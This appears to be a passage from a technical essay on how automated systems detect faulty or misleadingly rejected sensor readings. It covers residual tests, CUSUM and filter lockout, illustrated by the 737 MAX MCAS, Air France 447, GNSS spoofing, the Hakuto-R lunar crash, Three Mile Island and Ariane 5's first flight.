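The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, but a new control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), used only one of them on any flight. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. The MAX's larger engines tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack, and MCAS countered this by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Lala calls the angle-of-attack reading a single point of failure, because a false value from one vane was enough to activate MCAS.

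Two crashes followed, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Surfing Complexity's *Your lying virtual eyes*, an essay on automation and faulty sensors, quotes both investigations. On the Lion Air aircraft, the replacement vane had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and the repairers had not detected the error. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the angle recorded from the left vane became wrong shortly after takeoff.

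Each time it activated, MCAS could move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second for 9.3 seconds. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading was still high, MCAS could start again five seconds later. This cycle continued until the reading changed or the pilots switched off the electric trim.

The second vane could have revealed the problem, but the cockpit alert for a disagreement between the two was defective. According to a Reuters report that Lala reproduces, Boeing learned of the defect in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. A company review had found that the missing alert did not adversely affect safety. Boeing later acknowledged that it had fallen short in implementing the alert. A working alert would have given the pilots a useful clue, but MCAS would still have acted on the bad vane's readings until they intervened.

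The correction Boeing was preparing in June 2019 therefore changed MCAS itself as well as making the alert standard. The new software uses both vanes and filters out erroneous data. With only two readings, a computer cannot tell from the disagreement which one is right, so the safe response to a large difference is to stop MCAS, which makes the function fail-safe in Lala's sense. Stopping it is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, whereas an A330's flight computers need an angle of attack to provide their full protection.

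Boeing also limited what MCAS can do if a false reading gets through. MCAS no longer repeats its command after the pilots trim against it, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the elevators can counteract. These limits would still help if both vanes were wrong by the same amount, since comparing them would not reveal the error.

### What a vote assumes

A vote gives the right answer only if most of the sensors are right. Designers usually justify relying on a vote by assuming that faults are independent. Suppose each of three vanes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong on a given flight. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 3 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 3 in 100 million.

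Now suppose that one fault in a hundred has a common cause that makes all the vanes wrong in the same way. This adds a one-in-a-million chance of a false majority, making one more than 30 times as likely. Installing five vanes instead of three reduces the chance of a false majority from independent faults to about 1 in 100 billion, but the common cause still adds one in a million.

Airbus put the chance of two units on the A330 being wrong at once at less than one in a billion, which shows how much depends on this assumption. The company had already identified the same scenario for the A320. It based its A330 estimate on the manufacturers' analyses of how their units could fail. An analysis of how individual units fail is unlikely to include someone washing two vanes with the same hose, which is how two of the three vanes failed together near Perpignan.

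Location can also be a common cause of error, as on the 1991 test flight, when the two vanes on one side were wrong together. Identical sensors may also share a limit. A second inertial unit of the same type on Schiaparelli would probably have saturated during the same swing, and both units would then have given the same false rotation rate.

Designers reduce these risks by making redundant parts different and physically separating them. On the A330, the flight computers are in separate locations, and the primary and secondary computers have different hardware and software. Separate teams also wrote the software for the two channels of each computer. But both teams worked from the same specification, so using separate teams could not protect flight 72 from a flaw in that specification.

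Vanes from different manufacturers would be less likely to share a production fault, but ice could still block them all. A synthetic angle of attack is calculated from other measurements, so it does not depend on a vane being free to turn. On an aircraft with two vanes, it could also provide the third value needed for a vote.

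## How can it notice that all sensors of one kind are wrong together?

In a common-cause failure, such as the frozen vanes near Perpignan, one cause makes several sensors fail together, or a sensor and its monitor. When every sensor of one kind is wrong in the same way, the automation has to compare them with something else. Analytical redundancy does this by checking a sensor against a value calculated from different quantities with a physical model.

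An airliner's pitot probes, which measure airspeed, all work the same way and fly through the same cloud, so ice can block them all at once. Automation can notice this by checking the probes against other instruments that measure the wings' lift, because lift depends on airspeed.

### Calculating airspeed from lift

A pitot probe measures the pressure of air brought to rest in its tube. The computer calculates the speed from the difference between this pressure and the static pressure outside. Ice in the tube reduces the difference, so the indicated speed falls.

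The lift equation gives a second route to the same quantity:

L = ½ρV²S·C_L

Here L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, V the speed through it and S the wing area. C_L is the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack, and also on the flap setting and, at high speed, on the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). In flight, the lift equals nW, where W is the aircraft's weight and n is the load factor. An accelerometer measures n, which is 1 in steady level flight. Putting nW in place of L and solving for speed gives:

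V = √(2nW / (ρS·C_L))

Suppose the indicated airspeed falls from 275 to 60 knots while the angle of attack stays the same. Lift is proportional to the square of speed, and (60/275)² is 0.048, so if the drop were real, the wings would produce about 5% of their former lift and the accelerometer would read about 0.05 g. If the accelerometer still reads 1 g, the indicated airspeed is wrong.

A higher angle of attack could not explain the reading either. The lift coefficient would have to be 21 times as large to carry the full weight at 60 knots. But BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' report on Air France flight 447, states that an Airbus A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers its stall warning.

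The estimate is much less precise than a working pitot probe. A 10% error in weight changes the calculated speed by about 5%, or 14 knots at 275 knots. Errors in angle of attack matter more. According to BEA, one degree of angle of attack corresponds to about 25 knots of airspeed in cruise, compared with 5 knots during take-off and approach, so a vane that is wrong by one degree could put the cruise estimate off by 25 knots. That accuracy is poor for normal flying but more than enough to reveal an error of 215 knots.

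Designers also have to check that the second route is independent. To calculate true airspeed, the computer needs the air density, and therefore the temperature. But the A330 corrects its temperature reading with the Mach number, which comes from the pitot probes. Using indicated airspeed largely avoids this problem, because indicated airspeed is by convention calculated with the fixed density of air at sea level.

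Another check uses the wind, which the aircraft's computers calculate by comparing true airspeed with ground speed from the inertial units. In an example from BEA, an A330 at 35,000 feet is flying into a 30-knot headwind when ice reduces its indicated Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3. The calculated wind then changes to a 249-knot tailwind. A monitor that rejected sudden wind changes of that size would catch the fault even if all three probes iced up together, and it would not need the aircraft's weight or angle of attack.

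### How large a difference counts as a fault

The residual is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts. A residual of −215 knots is abnormal without any statistical test, but smaller residuals need one because both the sensor and the model are always slightly wrong.

Many navigation systems use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of quantities such as position and speed, and of the uncertainty in each. Each cycle, it predicts the next reading, compares this with the actual reading, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual reading. The residual, which is the actual reading minus the prediction, is called the innovation.

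Suppose the filter predicts 274 knots, with a standard deviation of 3 knots, and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 4 knots. If the two errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 5 knots, which is √(3² + 4²). The innovation test divides the innovation by this standard deviation and squares the result. A reading of 284 knots gives (10/5)², or 4. A reading of 60 knots gives more than 1,800.

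If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, the result follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 10.83 once in a thousand readings on average. A designer who can accept that rate of false rejections sets the threshold there, which in this example rejects any reading more than 16.5 knots from the prediction.

The same test can cover several readings at once, which can reveal a very unlikely combination even when each reading looks acceptable alone. The innovations form a vector ν with covariance matrix P, and the test value is νᵀP⁻¹ν. For three readings, the one-in-a-thousand threshold is 16.27.

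A small, lasting error may never cross such a threshold. The cumulative sum test, often called CUSUM, catches it by adding up the evidence from successive readings:

g_k = max(0, g_(k−1) + z_k − c)

In this formula, z_k is the residual for reading k, divided by its standard deviation. The constant c is an allowance subtracted every time, and g_k is the running total, which starts at zero and can never fall below it. The system raises an alarm when g_k exceeds a limit h. With c = 0.5 and h = 5, a run might look like this:

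| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_k | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| g_k | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes at the eighth reading, although no residual reached two standard deviations. With these settings and independent Gaussian noise, a lasting shift of one standard deviation takes about 10 readings to detect on average, and a lasting shift of two standard deviations takes about 4. False alarms occur about once every 930 readings.

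At ten readings a second, a false alarm every 930 readings means one every 93 seconds, so an alert to a pilot needs a higher limit. Doubling the limit h to 10 makes false alarms about 150 times rarer, or one in roughly four hours. It also roughly doubles the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation, to about 20 readings.

The formula detects only upward shifts, so a designer who also wants to catch falling readings runs a second sum with the sign of z_k reversed. With h at about 16.6, the two sums together produce one false alarm in some 1,400 hours. That matches the check described earlier, which waits for three readings in a row beyond three standard deviations. Their average delays are very different:

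| Lasting shift in the reading | Three in a row | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 2.4 hours | 3.4 seconds |
| 2 standard deviations | 30 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

However, the sum also accumulates the model's own errors. If someone enters a weight 5% too high, the speed calculated from lift will be about 7 knots too high for the whole flight. If the residual normally has a standard deviation of 5 knots, that is a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, and the alarm will sound within seconds even though every sensor is working. Designers therefore set c above the errors they expect from the model, but the alarm will then miss sensor faults smaller than c.

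### Why a slow drift can escape

A Kalman filter updates its estimate using every reading it accepts, including false ones. In the example above, the prediction is slightly more certain than the sensor, so the filter moves its estimate 36% (3²/5²) of the way towards each reading. The reading of 284 knots raises the estimate from 274 to 277.6.

Suppose the aircraft flies at constant speed while the sensor drifts upwards by 0.1 knots per cycle. The estimate follows the sensor and settles about 0.28 knots behind it, which is 0.1 divided by 0.36. After 1,000 cycles the sensor is wrong by 100 knots, but the innovation is still only 0.28 knots, far below the limit of 16.5. The cumulative sum also misses the drift, because 0.28 knots is about 0.06 standard deviations and the test subtracts 0.5 standard deviations at every step. In this filter, a drift would have to reach about 6 knots per cycle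 to trigger the innovation test reliably.

An accelerometer improves the prediction because it shows whether the aircraft is speeding up. But designers often let a filter estimate the accelerometer's small errors, or the wind, and the filter can then treat a slow enough drift in the airspeed readings as a change in one of those, which hides the fault.

The automation therefore needs at least one reference that the suspect sensor never corrects. The speed calculated from lift can be that reference if the filter's airspeed does not feed back into it. If the calculation is accurate to within 15 knots, it will miss a 5-knot drift but reveal the fault long before the error reaches 100 knots.

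### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. Each of the aircraft's three pitot probes had an electric heater and drains, and supplied a separate computer. Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but can enter the tube, and they block it if they arrive faster than the heater can clear them. According to BEA, such a blockage usually lasts one or two minutes.

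According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, work to replace the probes had begun two days before the accident. EASA had analysed earlier icing events and confirmed that the failure was severe, but decided not to make the replacement mandatory.

At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, then the autothrust. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the speed on the standby instrument fell moments later. The aircraft's computers had several ways to detect the problem. The autopilot needed at least two airspeeds that agreed. The flight control computers normally used the median of the three airspeeds, and rejected the readings if they diverged too far. They also stopped using airspeed if the value they were using dropped by more than 30 knots in one second, a check that works even when all three readings fall together. An aircraft that really lost speed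 at that rate would be decelerating at more than 1.5 g.

The automation therefore detected the fault almost at once, but its alerts did not make the cause clear. A sound like a cavalry charge accompanied the message that the autopilot was off. Other messages showed that the autothrust was off and the thrust was locked, and a chime sounded every five seconds until a pilot took over the thrust. These messages listed the lost functions but not the false airspeeds that caused the losses. The screen had room for seven lines, and any further messages stayed hidden until the crew cleared the first ones.

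The flight controls also changed to a mode called alternate law, which has no automatic protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds", but the crew never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which starts by setting a safe pitch and thrust.

False airspeed also affected other parts of the display. The A330 uses the Mach number to correct its static pressure, so a blocked probe made the indicated altitude fall by 300 to 350 feet on two of the three systems and briefly disturbed the displayed vertical speed. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times because it returned automatically whenever two airspeeds agreed again. Between 2:10:26 and 2:10:36, its target was a climb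 of 6,000 feet per minute. The left-hand and standby speeds were both still false, so at least one of the two agreeing speeds must have been false.

When the ice cleared from the right-hand probe, its reading jumped back up. The speed trend arrow could therefore also have been misleading, showing a strong acceleration at about the time the stall warning began, while the aircraft was losing speed.

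That warning started at 2:10:51, when the angle of attack was about 6 degrees. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. About 15 seconds later, all three displayed airspeeds were correct again, at 185 knots. The sensor fault had lasted about a minute, but the aircraft was now stalling. It reached 38,000 feet and began to fall.

At about 2:11:42, as the captain returned, the stall warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft was still stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and was descending at 10,000 feet per minute. The measured airspeeds had become invalid at that angle. The A330's warning computer ignored the angle-of-attack vanes whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, because a vane needs enough airflow to line up with it. The rule was meant to prevent false warnings.

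When the pilot flying pushed the nose down half a minute later, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. Pulling the nose up could therefore silence the warning, even though pushing it down was the correct action. Every valid angle of attack the computers had during the fall was above 35 degrees. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

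The 60-knot rule made the vanes dependent on the pitot probes, although they share no moving parts or pressure tubes. If ice alone pushed all three airspeed readings below 60 knots, the rule would silence a stall warning even though all three vanes were working.

Other data could have shown the stall without either sensor. The last recorded values were a descent rate of 10,912 feet per minute (108 knots) and a ground speed of 107 knots, with the nose 16 degrees above the horizon. If there was no wind, the aircraft was moving downwards at 45 degrees, so its angle of attack was about 61 degrees. With a headwind or tailwind of up to 30 knots, the angle would have been between 54 and 71 degrees, still far beyond the stall. The calculation needs only the aircraft's attitude and its motion relative to the ground. A monitor using it could have kept the stall warning on when the airspeeds became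 invalid.

The crew's actions remain central to the accident. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, they may have failed to recover because they thought the stall warnings were false or mistook the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of excessive speed. But the problem was wider than one crew. BEA examined 17 similar events and found that crews had difficulty analysing the situation and seldom used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Many considered the stall warning inconsistent with what they saw. Flying magazine reports that the investigators' recommendations included a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

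### Backup airspeed since the accident

Airbus had already developed a backup for lost airspeed. In 2006, FlightGlobal quoted the company as saying that, in some cases on A330s and A340s, contamination had left the air data system unable to isolate the faulty information. The backup showed pilots a speed scale calculated from angle of attack, with red and green bands, and they only had to "fly the green". Airbus (2007) described it as standard on the A380 and optional on the A320, A330 and A340. Pilots could use it only below 25,000 feet, so it could not help an aircraft cruising at 35,000.

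The newer version gives a speed in knots and works at all altitudes. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* explains that the computer calculates this "digital backup speed" mainly from angle of attack, load factor, weight and the position of flaps and landing gear, the same approach as the lift equation. It is accurate to within 15 knots, and the display puts a line through the last digit as a reminder. Pilots can switch it on with a button and switch it off once the probes recover.

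The new software also uses the calculated backup speed to check the air data sources. Older software disconnected the autopilot when two of the three sources were lost, because it had nothing to check the third against. The new software compares the third with the backup speed and can keep the autopilot engaged. If all three pitot-based speeds are lost, the autopilot can continue on the backup speed alone, with fewer modes. The crew also sees a list of each speed source's status and guidance on which to select, which addresses the gap in the alerts on flight 447.

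The backup also has a common-cause weakness, because it depends on the vanes. If they freeze at their cruising angle, as two did near Perpignan, the calculated speed barely changes as the aircraft slows. The pitot speeds would then be right and the backup wrong, and the automation would need another kind of measurement to determine which is correct. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes extracting airspeed from engine data, because debris affects an engine less than it affects a pitot probe.

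Many aircraft still lack the digital backup speed. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that 31% of the A320-family fleet and 11% of A330s have it, while the A380 version is still in development. It also reports that the function activates more than once a day across the fleet. Loss of reliable airspeed is evidently a recurring problem, though the figure does not separate iced probes from other causes or show how often the activation was necessary. A wider set of autopilot changes, which also covers faults in other systems, has reduced disconnections after system failures by 70%. All these figures come from the manufacturer, in a brochure that encourages airlines to install the software.

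### Satellite navigation under deception

People now deliberately deceive satellite receivers by spoofing, which means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals so that receivers calculate a false position or time. Jamming drowns the real signals in noise. A jammed receiver usually loses its position, which crews notice quickly, whereas a spoofed one keeps giving a position that looks normal. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin issued on 3 July, therefore rates spoofing as the greater risk. It adds that crews have no specific cockpit alert to distinguish spoofing from jamming.

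A second or third receiver does not help, because they all pick up the same counterfeit signals and compute the same false position. A receiver can also compare the satellites with one another to find a faulty one, but this check fails if the attacker supplies a complete set of consistent signals.

The false position then spreads to other systems. A terrain warning system looks up the ground around and ahead of the aircraft in a stored map. If the position or the satellite altitude is wrong, the system may wrongly predict an imminent collision and sound a "pull up" warning. EASA reports these false warnings in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led to steep climbs that the crew had not coordinated with air traffic control. The danger is greater because a terrain warning takes priority over alerts about other aircraft. Spoofing has also affected clocks, fuel calculations and the messages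 that controllers send by data link, and some effects have lasted after the aircraft left the area.

The bulletin lists the areas around conflict zones as the worst affected, including the eastern and southern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Middle East, the Baltic and the Arctic. It describes interference as increasingly intense, sophisticated and severe, but gives no counts. In June 2025, ministers from 13 European countries wrote to the European Commission asking for immediate action. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that the interference will persist. Its first aim is to contain the threat for at least three years, because technical solutions for every aircraft type are not possible in the short term.

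Until then, much of the cross-checking falls to pilots. EASA advises airlines to make sure that crews do the following near affected areas:

- check the aircraft's position against ground radio beacons and other sources that do not use satellites, and watch the navigation system's own estimate of its uncertainty
- compare satellite time with another clock
- listen closely to air traffic control frequencies, follow the manufacturer's instructions for suspected spoofing, and report unexpected or potentially unsafe irregularities

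The bulletin also proposes standard radio phrases. A pilot who climbs in response to a terrain warning linked to interference can say "GNSS pull up", followed by the level the aircraft is passing, so the controller can warn others nearby. Another phrase is for requesting a time check. Airlines may also use tablet applications that show recent interference along the route.

Automation could make some of these comparisons continuously. An inertial unit receives no radio signals, so spoofing cannot affect it directly. It typically drifts by about one nautical mile an hour. If the satellite position jumps by 20 miles in a minute, comparing it with the inertial position reveals the error immediately.

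An attacker can avoid the jump by starting the false position at the true one and slowly moving it away. An error that grows by half a metre per second reaches about one nautical mile in an hour, which is indistinguishable from ordinary inertial drift. If a Kalman filter uses satellite positions to correct the inertial unit, it will absorb the false movement as it absorbed the drifting airspeed, and the inertial position will become wrong too. A separate inertial solution that satellites never correct would expose the false position only after the error exceeded that solution's own drift. Ground beacons within range can set a tighter limit on the undetected error, which is one reason EASA wants countries to keep them working.

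Equipment changes will take longer. EASA and EUROCONTROL list work on a standard that would require receivers to recover after leaving an affected area, with public consultation expected in 2026 or 2027. Another group has just begun to study antennas with several elements, which can distinguish the directions signals come from. This could help detect a single spoofer, because its signals all come from one place, while real satellite signals come from across the sky.

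A simple altitude check can already identify some false terrain warnings. No mountain reaches 30,000 feet, so if reliable pressure altimeters show 35,000, a warning to pull up is false whatever position satellite navigation reports. On an approach among hills, the altimeters cannot rule out a warning so easily, and it may be true even if the crew has heard many false ones.

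## What happens when a check rejects a reading that is true?

Every sanity check assumes something about the world. A check can safely reject a terrain warning at 35,000 feet because no mountain is that high, and that will not change. Most checks rely on weaker assumptions, based on what engineers have seen before or expect on a planned route. When something new happens, a true reading can fail such a check, and the automation then discards the best evidence that the situation has changed.

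### The Hakuto-R Moon landing

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, the robotic lander Hakuto-R tried to land inside the Moon's Atlas crater. It got its altitude from an inertial measurement unit, which tracked its motion from a known starting point, and a laser rangefinder, which measured the distance to the ground. SpaceNews reports that the two agreed during the first part of the descent.

Then the lander crossed the crater's rim, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres. The rangefinder's reading correctly rose by the same amount. The inertial unit could not detect the drop because it measures only the lander's motion. According to ispace (2023), the Tokyo company that built the lander, the software treated the difference as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder's altitude from then on.

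When the lander calculated that it had reached the surface, it had slowed as planned to less than 1 metre per second, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending at that speed and would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel first, fell, and hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second. The cliff accounts for only 3 of the 5 kilometres, and ispace's announcement does not explain the rest. Drift in the inertial estimate, which the lander was no longer correcting, may have added to the error.

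Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company had included the rule "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". Schiaparelli's designers had chosen instead to keep using the radar. Both teams had decided before launch which source to use if the sources disagreed.

The rule might have worked at the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace moved the target to Atlas crater after the critical design review of February 2021, the last major check of the design, because the crater was more interesting scientifically and the company wanted to offer more to the customers whose instruments it carried. Quartz reports that ispace made the decision months before the December 2022 launch, while Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, says it was only one month before.

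ispace had run many landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. The simulations used real terrain data, according to Mehta, so a run over the crater's rim could have revealed the problem. Asked whether the lander might have succeeded at the original site, Ujiie told reporters that it might have had a chance, though he called the question "very hypothetical". The American company Draper had written the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

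For its second lander, ispace changed the software and chose the approach path more carefully. That lander also crashed, as Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports, so the flight did not show whether the changes were enough.

### Core temperatures at Three Mile Island

People reject true readings for the same reason. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The control panel showed the valve as closed because the indicator sensed only the electrical state of the valve's actuator. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, the water level fell below the top of the fuel, and part of the core melted.

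According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Investigation into Information Flow during the Accident at TMI* (1981), the temperature that day in the pipes carrying coolant out of the reactor rose above 620°F (327°C), the top of the console's scale. The pressure was about 700 pounds per square inch. Water at 620°F stays liquid only at 1,787 pounds per square inch or more, so the pipes had to contain steam. Steam that hot meant some of the fuel was probably above the water.

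The staff doubted that the sensors in the pipes were accurate in steam, so they checked them against the thermocouples, temperature sensors at the top of the core. The plant computer printed question marks for many of the thermocouples. A question mark could mean either that a thermocouple was damaged or that the core was dangerously hot, because the computer could not show temperatures above 700°F (371°C).

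Ivan Porter and four instrument technicians then measured the thermocouples directly with test equipment. Porter gave the station manager five readings, which ranged from below 100°F to above 2,000°F (1,093°C), and said the thermocouples might have melted and formed new junctions. The staff considered the readings unreliable. The low ones were almost certainly false, because the steam leaving the reactor was hotter than 700°F, and they made the high ones look doubtful too. But the wires in these thermocouples melt at about 2,550°F (1,400°C), so the melting that Porter gave as a reason to distrust the readings would also have meant that the core was extremely hot.

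Some of the technicians concluded that the core might be uncovered, but Porter did not pass this on. The team took a complete set of readings after he left, but none of the senior staff knew about those readings that day. The manager accepted that the core was hot. The staff confirmed the pipe temperatures with a second instrument and believed them, but nobody on site understood what steam that hot meant. They had no training or procedures for using the core thermocouples, and the NRC investigators doubted that people with their training should have inferred the extent of the damage.

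The investigators were more critical of what happened that afternoon. At 1:50 p.m., hydrogen from the overheated fuel burned inside the reactor building. The pressure jumped from about 3 to 28 pounds per square inch and fell back almost at once. The building had six pressure switches in two independent groups of three, and a group could start the water sprays only if at least two of its switches tripped. The sprays started, and some people in the control room heard a thud.

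Most of the staff still blamed an electrical fault or a faulty instrument. One supervisor could not see how such a large building could gain and lose pressure so fast. The plant's safety analysis supported this view by predicting that hydrogen would take about four months to reach a flammable concentration. Operators began to override the automatic response within a minute and stopped the spray pumps after about six minutes. The NRC investigators concluded that the licensed operators should have recognised the pressure rise as real, although they could not have been expected to foresee that much hydrogen.

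### How a filter locks out a good sensor

A single wrongful rejection usually does little harm, because the next reading can correct the estimate. In lockout, the estimate is so far from the truth that the filter rejects every correction, so the error grows.

Suppose a lander calculates that it is 1,000 metres above the ground and descending at 10 metres per second. It is actually descending at 8 metres per second, but regular rangefinder readings have kept its altitude estimate roughly right. It then crosses a cliff 300 metres high that is not in its software. The rangefinder sends one reading every ten seconds, with a noise standard deviation of 15 metres. The filter starts with an uncertainty of 20 metres and adds 5 metres every ten seconds.

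The gap between reading and estimate at first has a standard deviation of 25 metres, or √(20² + 15²), so an innovation test with a limit of three standard deviations allows a gap of 75 metres. Leaving out the noise in the individual readings, the descent continues like this:

| Seconds after the cliff | Calculated altitude | Filter's uncertainty | Rangefinder reading | Gap | Largest gap allowed |
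|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 m | 20 m | 1,300 m | 300 m | 75 m |
| 10 | 900 m | 25 m | 1,220 m | 320 m | 87 m |
| 20 | 800 m | 30 m | 1,140 m | 340 m | 101 m |
| 30 | 700 m | 35 m | 1,060 m | 360 m | 114 m |
| 100 | 0 m | 70 m | 500 m | 500 m | 215 m |

The filter rejects every reading, and after 100 seconds the lander calculates that it has reached the ground while it is still 500 metres up. Waiting longer would not help, because the gap between the readings and the lander's estimate grows by 20 metres every ten seconds, while the limit for accepting a reading grows by less than 15. The filter's uncertainty allows for a speed error of half a metre per second, but the real error is four times as large.

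Without the test, the filter would have moved 64% of the way to the first reading (20²/25²), leaving an error of 108 metres, which two more readings would have reduced to about 35 metres. The test is meant to protect the estimate from a bad sensor, but here it stops a good sensor from correcting a bad estimate.

### Remedies and their costs

**Rejected readings should stay visible.** The automation can stop using a reading for control but still display and record it, along with the reason for rejecting it. At Three Mile Island, the computer could have printed "above 700°F" when a thermocouple was off the scale and a question mark only when one was damaged. On Air France flight 447, a true stall warning stopped because the computer discarded the readings it was based on.

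A wider instrument scale also helps. The NRC listed the instruments' insufficient range among the reasons nobody recognised the inadequate cooling at Three Mile Island. According to Nakamura and Tóth (2011), in *Effectiveness of Core Exit Thermocouple (CET) Indication in Accident Management*, the NRC then required three kinds of cooling indication in reactors of this type: core exit thermocouples, a way to track the amount of coolant, and better monitors of how far the coolant is from boiling. Showing more data gives a busy operator more to read, and the operator may act on a reading that really is false. It also doesn't help a vehicle that has to react before anyone can look at the data.

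The automation should count consecutive rejections. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, a working sensor and a correct estimate will produce five rejections in a row about once in seven trillion attempts. A run of rejections therefore shows that something is wrong, but not whether the sensor or the estimate is at fault, so the automation should suspect both. In the example, five rejections take 40 seconds, during which the lander descends 320 metres.

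The filter can increase its uncertainty faster when it rejects readings. If it adds 20 metres after each rejection instead of 5, the limit for accepting a reading reaches 422 metres after 60 seconds, when the gap between the reading and the filter's estimate is 420 metres. The filter then accepts the reading and moves its estimate 99% of the way to it, which reduces the error to about 5 metres.

However, the filter can also accept a false reading this way. If its estimate were correct and a fault added 300 metres to the rangefinder's output, the filter would accept the false altitude after only 40 seconds, and the error in its estimate would jump from zero to about 293 metres. This remedy therefore suits systems in which a wrong estimate is more likely than a lasting sensor fault.

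The software can run two filters, one that assumes the sensor has failed and one that assumes the estimate is wrong, and check which better predicts the next readings. A rangefinder stuck at 1,300 metres would keep sending 1,300. In the example, the readings keep falling by about as much as the lander descends, as a working rangefinder's would over lower ground.

Suppose that, on a plain, a sudden jump in a rangefinder's reading is ten times as likely to come from a sensor fault as from an unexpected cliff. If the next few readings then follow the descent, which a working rangefinder's almost always would and a faulty one's would only 1% of the time, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the cliff. On a route that crosses a known crater rim, a cliff is the more likely explanation from the start.

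Even after Hakuto-R stopped using the rangefinder, its motion contradicted its altitude estimate. A lander at zero altitude and still descending at 1 metre per second should touch the ground almost at once. After another minute without contact, the calculated altitude would have been about 60 metres below the surface. Software could have used this contradiction to reject the estimate, although the lander might no longer have had enough fuel to land.

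Designers who compare explanations this way have to estimate how often each fault occurs and how it would affect the readings, and there is little data on rare faults. They also have more software to test. Some faults remain ambiguous, since the readings from a rangefinder that always reads 300 metres too high also fall during the descent.

**An independent third source can help settle a disagreement between two sensors.** On Hakuto-R, a radar altimeter could have confirmed the laser rangefinder's reading. A second inertial unit would have agreed with the first, because neither can measure the ground, and a vote would then have rejected the rangefinder two to one. Extra instruments add mass, power use and cost, which are hard to accommodate on a small lander. A terrain map adds no weight, but it helps only if the vehicle knows its horizontal position and someone updates the map when the route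 changes.

The software can keep testing a rejected sensor and use it again after, say, ten readings that are consistent with one another and with the vehicle's motion. It should not require these readings to agree with the old estimate, because that would keep the sensor locked out.

Letting a rejected sensor return can also let an intermittent fault return, like the spikes on Qantas flight 72. An A330 can exclude such a unit for the rest of the flight because it has two others. Hakuto-R had only one working measurement of its height above the ground, so permanently excluding that measurement was much riskier. Designers can reduce the risk of readmission by requiring a longer run of good readings each time the sensor returns, and by limiting how far the first accepted reading can move the estimate.

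## How can a system notice that the assumptions of its design no longer hold?

Hakuto-R's rangefinder was working, but the lander's software was designed for flatter ground than there was at its new landing site. To notice this kind of problem, a system has to check both its readings and the conditions its designers relied on.

### Ariane 5's first flight

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded, according to the inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996). It had behaved normally for the first 36 seconds (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). Then both of its inertial reference systems, which measure orientation and movement, failed almost together.

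Their software came from the slower Ariane 4. According to BTW Media's summary of the inquiry's findings, an alignment function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off was still running. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal motion into a 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 5's trajectory the number grew too large. Nothing protected this conversion, so it caused an error, and the specified response was to shut down the unit. The backup was identical, and the two units failed about one data cycle apart.

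Shutting down a unit makes sense if the unit is broken and its backup is not. Here the measurements were sound, but the assumption that the number would always fit had failed. A faulty sensor usually disagrees with its neighbours, and switching to another one solves the problem. When a design assumption fails, independent sensors can all agree, and every copy of the software produces the same error. The system should then keep the readings and change how it uses them.

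Engineers could have found this error before launch by comparing the planned trajectory with the largest value the number could hold. But the specification for the inertial units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and the full-system tests simulated the units' outputs instead of using the real units. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for tests with real equipment and realistic inputs, and for switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off. It also says no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data.

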